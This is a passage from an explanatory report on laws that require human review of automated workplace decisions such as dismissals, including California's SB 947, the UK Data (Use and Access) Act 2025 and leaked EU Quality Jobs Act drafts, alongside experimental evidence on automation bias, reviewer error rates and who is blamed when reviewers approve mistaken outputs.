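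It need not include her score, the reasons for the dismissal or what the reviewer read. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used, and may learn from it that the software compared complaints calls with ordinary ones. But SB 947 gives her no right to have anyone decide again. The contact person must give her information but can leave the dismissal in place.

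The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a check takes an hour of a reviewer's time and costs $60, then considering the penalty alone, an employer saves money by skipping checks unless the state catches at least 12% of the skipped ones. Skipping all 60 checks would cost the call centre $30,000 if each counted as one violation. Other remedies are more threatening. In a civil action, a court can order the employer to stop and can award punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law also mentions reinstatement. During an investigation, the Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief to preserve the status quo, which might keep an agent in her job.

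These powers help only if officials use them. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which collects official digests of the bill's versions, shows that an earlier draft let workers sue for damages and a later one removed that right. The legislature also changed the bill so that the Labor Commissioner may enforce the law but no longer has to. Public prosecutors can also bring cases. Employees may still be able to sue for certain labour-law penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, because SB 947 does not exclude it.

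SB 947 lets unions waive the law for their members through a collective agreement. The agreement must state the waiver explicitly, set out pay and working conditions, and provide "protection from algorithmic management", which SB 947 does not define. A strong union could obtain more than the law offers, such as a right to have a panel reconsider every dismissal, but a weak one could accept a vague paragraph about fairness in exchange for a pay rise, and it is not clear who would stop it. A narrower exemption covers aircraft development and defence work where federal rules or contracts require an automated system.

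### How the bill got weaker

California's legislature had passed a similar bill, SB 7, in September 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. The record attached to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) shows that the veto stood. SB 7 would have made employers tell workers about a system before using it. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) reports that Newsom called this requirement overly burdensome in his veto message. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, dropped advance notice from the second one.

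| | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947, April 2026 | SB 947, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person must review | The employer relies primarily on the output | The output assists the decision | The employer relies primarily on the output |
| What the reviewer does | Evaluates the output and considers additional information | Conducts an independent investigation | Corroborates the decision, if need be from the system's own data |
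| Notice before use | Yes | No | No |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Forbidden | Forbidden | No specific rule |
| Deactivations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The April version of the bill, described in another California Legislature analysis, would have made the call centre investigate all 60 recommendations, however little weight it gave them. It would also have barred the company from judging agents on the complaints line mainly by angry customers' ratings. When the Senate approved the bill, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney still promised in a press release "independent verification" and a ban on using workers' personal information to predict what they would do.

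SB 947 keeps little of SB 7's ban on prediction. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 7 forbade employers to use a system to "identify, profile, predict, *or* take adverse action against" workers for exercising their rights. The wording in SB 947 is "predict *and* take adverse action". An employer that used software to predict which agents would probably join a union, and then took no action against them, would have broken the SB 7 rule but seems to fall outside the SB 947 rule. Federal labour law might still apply.

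The final text of SB 947 also replaced "worker" with "employee" almost everywhere. The bill therefore probably does not cover most Californian drivers for apps such as Uber, who are independent contractors under a law that voters approved in 2020. California now protects warehouse workers better than these drivers, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive gives app couriers a right to a human decision that warehouse workers lack.

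The bill's supporters and employers argued about different things. Sen. Jerry McNerney said in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that the union-backed bill would be the first such law in the country. He had argued earlier that there were "no safeguards in place", which was an exaggeration, because the state's anti-discrimination rules on automated systems had applied since October 2025. But those rules do not help an agent whom software treats badly for reasons unrelated to her sex, race or any other protected ground. Employers objected mostly to paperwork and to the vagueness of the thresholds. They were right about the vagueness, which remains. They gained a good deal on notice, because SB 947 requires the call centre to tell only the agents it punishes, whereas under SB 7 all 2,000 would have learned that software was scoring them while there was still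 time to ask how.

### A human afterwards

The United Kingdom moved the other way in 2025. It used to forbid solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied, as the EU still does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with four new articles of the UK's data protection law:

- Article 22A contains the test of meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.
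- Article 22B keeps a restriction for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for the rest, including human intervention on request.
- Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, and add to the safeguards.

Data protection law therefore allows a British call centre to let software dismiss an agent, provided the software does not use sensitive data such as her sickness record. Under Article 22D, a future minister could decide whether clicking through a queue of recommendations counts as meaningful human involvement, and so change which employers must provide the safeguards, without a new Act of Parliament. Employment law also limits what the call centre can do, because a tribunal may find a dismissal unfair if nobody heard the employee's side first.

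The British rule could turn out better for an agent on the complaints line than SB 947, which looks stricter because it never lets software alone dismiss anyone. In California, a reviewer could recalculate her score from the same data, confirm it and send her a notice. In Britain, she would lose her job without anyone having reviewed the decision, but she could then tell a person about the complaints line, and that person would need the power to reinstate her. She would have to know her rights, act on them and manage without pay in the meantime. An agent who would never think to contest her dismissal does better in California if the reviewer there is diligent.

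Neither law provides for both a check before the dismissal and a review after it. A company could provide both with moderate effort. The 60 checks take 60 hours, and if they remove most of the mistakes, fewer people will ask for a review.

### Disclosure and audits without a reviewer

Some American laws let employers automate decisions but require them to disclose certain information. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, requires employers that use AI in decisions including discipline and discharge to tell workers. It also forbids uses that discriminate, but does not require a person to consider the case. New York City's audit law works similarly for hiring and promotion but does not cover dismissals.

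The call centre could probably comply with a disclosure rule by adding a paragraph to its staff handbook. That paragraph would still be somewhat useful, because an agent who knows that software scores her calls can ask to leave the complaints line, and her union can ask how the score works.

An audit would compare how often the software recommends dismissal for different groups. If women made up 40% of the agents but 70% of those on the complaints line, an auditor might notice that the tool recommended dismissing women more often and trace the difference to the assignments. If the same share of men and women worked on that line, the audit would show no disparity and would miss the ten unfair recommendations. A human requirement and an audit therefore find different mistakes. California's legislators could have required both, but SB 947 requires no audit.

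### The EU's leaked drafts

The European Commission plans to combine several kinds of rule in its Quality Jobs Act, a proposal on working conditions with a chapter on algorithmic management. As of 9 December 2026, the Commission was due to present the proposal on 15 December. Journalists had obtained drafts, which could still change.

Stanciuc reports that the drafts would forbid employers to use AI on brain data to judge workers' mental ability or track their mental activity. One draft would let national governments permit this for "specific and duly justified purposes", such as integrating workers with disabilities or tracking stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk settings. Some countries might then allow a headset that warns a crane operator of exhaustion, but one that ranks office workers by concentration would be unlawful.

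A fatigue monitor and a productivity monitor can use the same sensor, which complicates the exceptions that the Commission understandably wants. An employer that keeps its operators' readings can see who concentrated best last month. A prohibition that depends on purpose therefore loses part of the enforcement advantage of prohibitions, because somebody has to check what the employer did with the data.

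The drafts also cover dismissal. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that a leaked text would bar algorithms from firing workers, outlaw emotion tracking, and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. Whether the rule on firing is really a ban depends on its wording, as it did in Sacramento. If it forbids only dismissal by software alone, the call centre could keep its recommendations and have a manager approve them. If it forbids employers to base a dismissal on a score at all, the call centre would have to find other evidence. Letting unions request a review is more unusual. Five agents from the complaints line might never connect their cases, but a union representing all five could ask for a review of the score itself.

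Unions asked the Commission on 7 December to rework the proposal, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation has been calling for a separate directive on AI at work that would include a right "to challenge and overturn automated decisions", reports industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions. Taken literally, a right to overturn goes well beyond a right to review, since a reviewer may decide that the employer was correct. Employers doubt that new legislation is needed at all. Agence Europe's *Quality jobs* reports that the employers' organisation BusinessEurope and the unions took opposite positions on this in the first consultation.

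The GDPR and the AI Act already apply to employers, but Aloisi and De Stefano argue that both laws leave gaps. The AI Act does not cover software that doesn't meet its definition of AI, and a simple formula for combining call lengths and ratings might not meet it. A company can also comply with data protection law while setting targets that no reasonable person could meet. Aloisi and De Stefano want to ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity, and to require human review and the suspension of harmful systems.

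Even after the Commission publishes its proposal, employers will have years to prepare. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. Parliament and the member states must agree on the text, and governments must then write any directive into national law. Most of them missed the deadline for the last one, on platform work.

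### Does requiring a human excuse bad tools?

A ban broad enough to cover every harmful automated decision would also cover thousands of trivial ones. Adams-Prassl would replace broad bans with narrow ones, such as a ban on automated dismissal, and rely on other forms of human involvement for other decisions.

Ben Green, who surveyed government policies on human oversight, argues that relying on people instead can make a faulty tool seem acceptable. Officials can point to the person checking the tool rather than defend the tool itself. If that person cannot reliably catch the tool's mistakes, the public is falsely reassured and the person is blamed for them. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval.

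He writes about governments, whereas private employers do not normally need public approval for their management methods. But the argument also applies to a vendor that answers every question about accuracy by saying its product only makes recommendations.

Suppose such a vendor sells the call centre software meant to detect dishonesty from agents' voices, and it works no better than chance. Of the 2,000 agents, 20 are falsifying their hours. The software flags 100 agents, including, on average, one of the 20. A perfect investigator with independent evidence clears the other 99, so nobody loses a job unfairly and the human requirement has worked as intended. But 99 honest people have been investigated, 19 of the 20 cheats remain undetected, and the company has no reason to stop using the software, because every dismissal is sound.

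In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from using lie detectors, including machines that analyse stress in the voice. A narrow exception lets an employer investigating a specific loss give a polygraph test to an employee it reasonably suspects. Even then, the employer may not dismiss her because of the result without additional supporting evidence. The grounds for suspecting her, which the employer must have before the test, can count as that evidence.

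Congress thus used both a ban and a human requirement, and it insisted on evidence that did not come from the machine. SB 947 does not require such evidence, so if the dishonesty software were lawful, a reviewer could listen to the same recording, hear the same tremor and call the output corroborated. The independent investigation in the June version would have discouraged useless tools as well as mistaken dismissals, because an employer that had to look for outside evidence 100 times and found it once would soon doubt that the tool was worth its price.

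Adams-Prassl and Green disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since narrow bans are compatible with both positions. Whether a tool calls for a ban depends on what a reviewer could correct or undo. A manager can learn something about an agent's work from call lengths, and a manager who knows about the complaints line can correct for what they leave out. It is hard to say what evidence, apart from an agent's own word, would show that the calmness software had misread her feelings. She has also had to sound calm for a machine all month, and a reviewer cannot undo that by throwing out the score.

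## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

A human check protects applicants and workers only if the reviewer corrects wrong outcomes without changing right ones. Laws that require such a check are mostly written on the assumption that reviewers will do this. Researchers have tested that assumption in online experiments and, more recently, inside recruitment firms. Reviewers often did badly, though how badly depended on the task and on what information they had that the software lacked.

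### Choosing between equals

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States a job description and five résumés, and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. A separate panel had rated these four as about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard answers from people who weren't paying attention.

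Participants first did the task without software, then three more times with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral. Another had roughly as much racial bias as the researchers had measured in three real language models. The most extreme set recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

Participants favoured White and non-White candidates about equally when they worked alone or with neutral recommendations. When the recommendations were biased, their choices closely followed the bias. For well-paid jobs, the realistically biased software favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and people using it did so 75% of the time. Under the most extreme recommendations for those jobs, participants favoured the same group as the software in about 90% of cases. They followed the software whether its recommendations matched racial stereotypes or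 went against them, so existing prejudice alone does not explain their choices.

Participants had to choose three of the four qualified people, so "favouring" White candidates meant choosing both of them and one of the two non-White candidates. If participants did so 90% of the time, each White candidate would have a 95% chance of an interview and each non-White candidate 55%, an adverse impact ratio of 0.58.

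Participants who thought poorly of the software's advice were still influenced by it. Among those who rated the advice as poor, extreme recommendations in favour of non-White candidates cut the chance of favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the advice had not been important to them, choices shifted by only four points when the extreme bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 when it went against them. They may have recognised only the more familiar kind of bias. Experience may not protect recruiters either. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI still tended to accept its inconsistent advice.

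Few of Wilson's participants had much experience of hiring, and nobody's job was at stake. The more important limit is that the four candidates were equally good, so following the software never meant choosing a worse one, and nobody could have called any single choice a mistake. The experiment shows that people pass on a machine's bias when they have no better reason to choose, but it doesn't show that they would approve an obviously worse candidate. In a large pool of applicants, though, many people near the cut-off are about equally good.

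### Professionals who ignored half the advice

People who hire for a living behaved quite differently in an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the outcome was not much better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

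In the hiring half of the study, members of the public first added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people, described by sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one from each pair to "hire". Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done the sums. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use sex or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and was biased towards men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

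The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the software graded one candidate well above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned more by following the software. They also followed the two models equally often, so the warning seems to have made no difference.

Yet this weak influence was enough to change who got hired. Professionals deciding alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic model, the preference for women became a preference for men, and Italians were also disadvantaged. A small influence matters if it is always in the same direction. For example, if a recruiter would have picked the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs, but switches to the man in five of those because of the software, she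 ends up picking 47 women.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The reviewers disagreed with the software almost half the time, but they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and some of its bias still influenced their decisions. An auditor who looked only at override rates would therefore have judged the reviewers too favorably.

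The task was artificial, because employers don't choose accountants by guessing their arithmetic from their income. The generic model also predicted the sums more accurately (91% against 85%), which gave participants a financial reason to use it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, interviewees said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they seldom learned how their decisions had turned out.

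### Inside recruitment firms

Recruiters have looked better in studies of their ordinary work. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, they see a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip, before they search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results for men and women across 58,765 real vacancies. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the software alone. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people themselves produced the fairest lists.

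In this non-randomised study, recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to consult the list, partly by how hard the vacancy looked, so the two sets of vacancies may differ in other ways. Kaya works at Jobindex, which does not know who eventually got the jobs. The company hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender from recruiters, which makes it harder for them to copy a preference for men. That may explain part of the contrast with Wilson's experiment, in which names and student associations signalled each candidate's race.

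In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied AI interviews in the Philippines with a firm that recruits customer service staff for large companies. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before making the decision.

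Of the applicants whom the researchers assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a 12% increase. The proportion still in the job after a month also rose, by 17%, so fluent but empty interviews do not seem to have misled the recruiters. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The newest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive, though *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that only some of the hires had performance records. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

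The recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when the AI had conducted the interview than when they had done it themselves. This looks like sensible caution about information they had not collected.

A third study, *Better Together* (2025), reports a similar benefit. In its two field experiments, finalists selected with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those selected from résumés.

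These recruiters searched for candidates or judged an interview when the software had not yet decided anything, which is unlike the review that most laws require. The field studies are good evidence for letting software collect information and having people decide, but much weaker evidence on whether a manager would notice that a finished recommendation to dismiss someone was wrong.

Reviewers also cannot correct decisions they never see. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, ran 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs through GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using two procedures. In the first, the model judged each pair in a single step, while in the second, an AI agent for the employer and another for the candidate exchanged evidence before the decision. With GPT-5.5, 33.3% of applications advanced under the first procedure and 39.3% under the second. The second procedure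 also rejected some applications that the first had advanced, and no change to the first procedure's threshold recovered everyone the second consistently selected. An engineer's choice of procedure therefore determines which applicants a recruiter can help.

### Older evidence on automation bias

Psychologists were studying how people fail to correct automated aids long before anyone used language models to hire. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a recruiter never opens the file of a good applicant whom the software ranked low. In an error of commission, someone follows the machine despite evidence against it, as when a manager signs a warning for lateness with the worker's approved leave on the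 screen. Experts make both kinds of error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Reviewers can also overrule the machine when they shouldn't. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, and those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. On average, then, these exceptions seem to have come more from bias or error than from insight the test missed. Length of stay is a narrow measure, though, and a manager might reasonably prefer a brilliant worker who leaves after a year.

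Better software can make its users perform worse, because people have little reason to keep checking a tool that is usually right. Kaya and Bogers summarise an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who gave recruiters AI of differing quality and found signs that they were "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, but with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones.

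Green found the same two failings in government. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also found that judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else, apparently without noticing.

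His review includes an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They had information about the child from the caller that the score did not take into account. A personnel officer who has spoken to the worker, and not just looked at the dashboard, is in a similar position.

### When a second look adds mistakes

With *e* again as the system's error rate, *c* as the share of errors the reviewer catches and *s* as the share of sound outputs she overturns, the error rate after review is

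*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

The final error rate is the sum of the errors the reviewer misses and the errors she adds. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors but overturns 10% of its correct outputs, she misses errors in 7% of all cases and adds errors in 9%, so the final error rate is 16%.

This reviewer has some skill, because she is three times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. But right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so three out of four of her overrides are mistakes.

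Review helps when the final rate is below *e*. Solving for *e* gives the system error rate above which a particular reviewer is worth having:

*e* > *s* / (*s* + *c*).

For her, that is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. She would improve a bad system and harm a good one.

| System's error rate | Errors caught | Sound outputs overturned | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
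| 10% | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| 10% | 70% | 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 34% |

When a system errs in 10% of cases, a reviewer can reduce errors more by leaving correct outputs alone than by catching more wrong ones. Suppose she catches 30% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct outputs. Raising her catch rate to 70% would still leave more errors than the system made alone, while cutting her wrongful overrides to 2% would bring the error rate below 10%. Her task gets harder as the system improves. If it errs in 1% of cases, she must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one to reduce errors. Green similarly points out that employers and agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask people to check them.

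A catch rate of 30% is consistent with a 2025 study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. Checking a message is different from checking a dismissal, but suppose workplace reviewers caught the same share of errors and the machine was wrong 10% of the time. They would then introduce more errors than they corrected if they overturned more than about 3% or 4% of sound outputs.

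So far the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for discipline. Let a wrongful warning be *k* times as bad as wrongly cancelling a deserved one. If ten of 100 proposed warnings are wrong, the reviewer who catches 30% of the wrong ones and overturns 10% of the deserved ones leaves seven wrongful warnings and cancels nine deserved ones. The harm is 7*k* + 9, compared with 10*k* without review, so she is worth having if *k* is more than three. Most people would probably say that losing a job unfairly is more than three times as bad as keeping one undeservedly, so even this mediocre reviewer can be justified for dismissals. But cancelling all 100 warnings does harm of 90, so if *k* is above about 11.6, the employer would do better to ignore the software. In hiring, *k* is much closer to one, so this argument for the reviewer mostly fails.

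The catch rate also has to count errors in cases that never reach the reviewer. For example, a filter might reject 900 of 1,000 applicants, 45 of them wrongly, and pass the other 100, 20 of them wrongly. A recruiter who reviews only those 100 and spots 14 of the 20 errors has caught 70% of the errors among the applicants she reviewed, but only 22% of the filter's 65 errors.

The same person's *c* and *s* can also change. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the errors of a system that is wrong in 20% of cases, and overturns 2% of its sound outputs. The final error rate is 9.6%. If the employer then buys a system that is wrong in only 10% of cases and the reviewer stops checking its outputs, the final error rate rises to 10%. Decisions get slightly worse even though the system is better.

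### What made reviewers better

Having people decide before they see the machine's answer has some of the best support. Green cites experiments in which this improved the joint result. Recruiters in the Jobindex study produced the fairest lists even though they saw the recommendations first, but they then searched for candidates themselves, and the study found that more deliberation led to fairer outcomes. Perhaps the order matters less than whether the person does some independent work.

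*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Pay seems to be less effective, since the European professionals earned more for better choices and still ignored good advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people stop monitoring a machine properly when other tasks compete for their attention. Employers may underestimate how much attention review takes. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters in the Philippine experiment needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones. A firm that cuts its recruiting staff based on the hours saved on interviewing will leave the remaining recruiters too busy to review well.

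Training has not reliably helped reviewers correct the machine. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, a sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious links between race and status. These participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. Practice may not help much either. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

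Explanations can do harm. In studies that Green reviewed, people who saw an explanation trusted the algorithm more even when it was wrong, and in one case even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. This is a problem for laws that require reviewers to understand a system's logic. Reviewers still need to know what a score measures and leaves out, but a plausible explanation beside each score may only make the score more persuasive.

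Feedback might help reviewers correct the machine, but this has not been well established. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. That would at least address the professionals' complaint that they never learned how their decisions turned out.

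### Making oversight prove itself

Green concludes that legislators should stop assuming that human oversight works and instead presume it ineffective until an agency shows otherwise. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 14 relied on human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input, but none required anyone to test people and the algorithm together before using them.

Under his proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, no matter how accurate they were. For other uses, whether an algorithm is justified depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

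| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

In employment, checking whether an applicant has a driving licence needs little discretion, and deciding whether to dismiss someone for misconduct needs a lot.

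If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must then show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests cheap experiments with laypeople first, then laboratory tests with the practitioners who will use the tool, and monitoring once the tool is in use. One of his models for the public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

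Private employers have no council to ask, but they could run the tests. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, made a similar proposal for the EU's AI Act, that human oversight should be tested and not relied on if it fails to prevent harm or makes outcomes worse. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) gives a good reason to test the software together with the person using it, arguing that the fairness of such decisions also depends on that person's authority, beliefs and incentives. In the European experiment, for example, the professionals still discriminated by nationality when they used a model that ignored it.

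One objection is that Green puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to use an algorithm. Where the evidence is missing, his default is for people to decide alone, and nobody has to show that they do it well. The managers whom Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied could have decided alone under this rule without any evidence that they chose well. A fairer rule would compare the person, the software, and both together, and require evidence for whichever the employer chooses.

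Testing also requires knowing the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a machine has unduly influenced a reviewer without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Fairness is even harder to judge, because EU discrimination law depends more on context and judges' intuition than on a statistical measure that a vendor could build in. This objection is weaker in disciplinary cases, where many errors concern recorded facts, such as whether a worker was on approved leave.

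The choice of test subjects can also change the result. Wilson's online participants copied the software closely, while the European professionals chose its preferred candidate little more than half the time. A company that tested only laypeople might spend money on preventing people from following the software uncritically, then discover that its managers' real fault was ignoring good advice. An employer should therefore not skip Green's second round of tests, which uses practitioners.

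Small employers have a more basic problem, which is that they have too few cases to tell whether a reviewer helps. If a reviewer catches six of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. If she overturns six of 200 sound outputs, the true rate could be about 1% to 6%. With a system that errs in 10% of cases, a reviewer within those ranges could clearly help or clearly do damage. Few firms will have 220 cases to spare for a test, let alone the thousands needed for a reliable answer. Vendors could pool results from many customers, but those results may not apply to a particular firm, since reviewers at a careful firm may have more time than reviewers at a careless one.

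Accuracy is only one reason for involving a person. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies from 2026 in which applicants whom an AI had rejected thought better of the organisation when a human manager reviewed the rejection. The studies did not establish that the reviewed decisions were more accurate or fair. An employer might reasonably keep a reviewer who fails Green's test so that workers can explain themselves to somebody, but it should not tell them that the reviewer is there to catch the software's mistakes.

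## Who answers when a person approves the machine's mistake

Even a well-trained reviewer will sometimes approve a wrong decision, and someone then has to answer for it. That can mean explaining the decision, being legally liable for it, or risking a penalty such as losing a job or a contract. These responsibilities can fall on different people, and the person penalized may be the one least able to explain the decision.

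### One wrongful dismissal

For example, an agent on the call centre's complaints line might score below 40 for three months because her calls with angry customers are long. The software recommends dismissing her. The reviewer, a junior personnel officer, sees her three scores but not which line she works on. He has 30 recommendations to finish that morning and approves hers.

| | Reasons they could give | Legal liability to the agent | Likely sanction |
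|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the software calculates the score | Usually none, because she has no contract with it | Losing a customer |
| Employer | The official reason for the dismissal | Liable if the dismissal was unlawful | Damages or a fine |
| Head of personnel | Why a score below 40 leads to dismissal, and why reviewers do not see assignments | Rarely liable in person | Little, unless a superior asks questions |
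| Reviewer | That her scores were below 40 | Rarely liable in person | A reprimand or dismissal |

The head of personnel chose the cut-off score and what the reviewer sees, and so can give the most useful reasons for a decision. The reviewer can only repeat the score but is the easiest person to discipline, because his name is on the approval.

The employer's liability depends on where this happens. A British tribunal could find the dismissal unfair and award compensation. In California, where most employees work at will, a mistaken dismissal is not unlawful in itself, so the agent would need to show something more, such as discrimination or a breach of SB 947.

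An employer can be liable for a dismissal even if the person who approved it acted in good faith. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), two supervisors resented a hospital technician's duties as an army reservist and made accusations against him. The hospital's head of personnel, who did not share their hostility, reviewed his file and dismissed him. The US Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable, because the supervisors had meant to get him dismissed and their accusations had helped cause the dismissal.

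The agent's case is similar because an innocent person approved a bad recommendation. But the Staub rule requires somebody to have had a hostile motive, and the software has none. She would have to rely on a law that does not require a motive, such as disparate impact law or, in Britain, unfair dismissal law.

### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving complex automated systems and how the press covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a whole system fails, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. MIT Technology Review describes one of Elish's cases, in which investigators blamed a disaster on both poor system design and insufficient pilot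 training, but the public blamed only the pilots.

The call centre's reviewer could easily end up in this position. He had the formal power to reject the recommendation but lacked the one fact that would have given him a reason to. If the agent's story reaches a newspaper, the company can blame the dismissal on "human error", announce that it has retrained or replaced the reviewer, and keep using the same score.

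The comparison with accidents is limited, because most wrongful dismissals don't attract the investigators and reporters that a disaster does. In most companies, probably nobody takes the blame. The reviewer risks being blamed mainly when the worker sues or complains publicly and the employer needs to show that it has done something.

A company can also put the blame on the software. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, recalls a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice about a fare. The airline argued that the chatbot, not the company, was responsible for the advice, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed. Montgomery regards "the system decided" and "a person decided" as two versions of the same evasion, and thinks institutions choose whichever does them less harm. Amazon's representatives gave both accounts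 of decisions at its Baltimore warehouse. A lawyer defending a dismissal said the system decided, and a spokesperson told the press that a person did. One of the accounts is sometimes true, but there is good reason to doubt a company whose account changes with its audience.

### Should the law name the reviewer?

A legal duty to tell workers who reviewed their cases might make reviewers more careful. In the experiment by Skitka and her co-authors, people who had to account for their accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid. But the letter would name the junior officer, not whoever decided to show him only three scores. Naming only him would therefore make a moral crumple zone more likely.

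Lawmakers have mostly avoided this question. Both SB 947 and the EU's Platform Work Directive give the worker a contact person, who need not be the reviewer. European data protection law also tends to keep reviewers anonymous. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, a former employee who was also a customer wanted to know who had looked at his account. The EU Court of Justice held that he had a right to know when and why staff had consulted his data, but not to know their names unless he needed them to exercise his own rights effectively. Even then, the employees' interests had to be considered.

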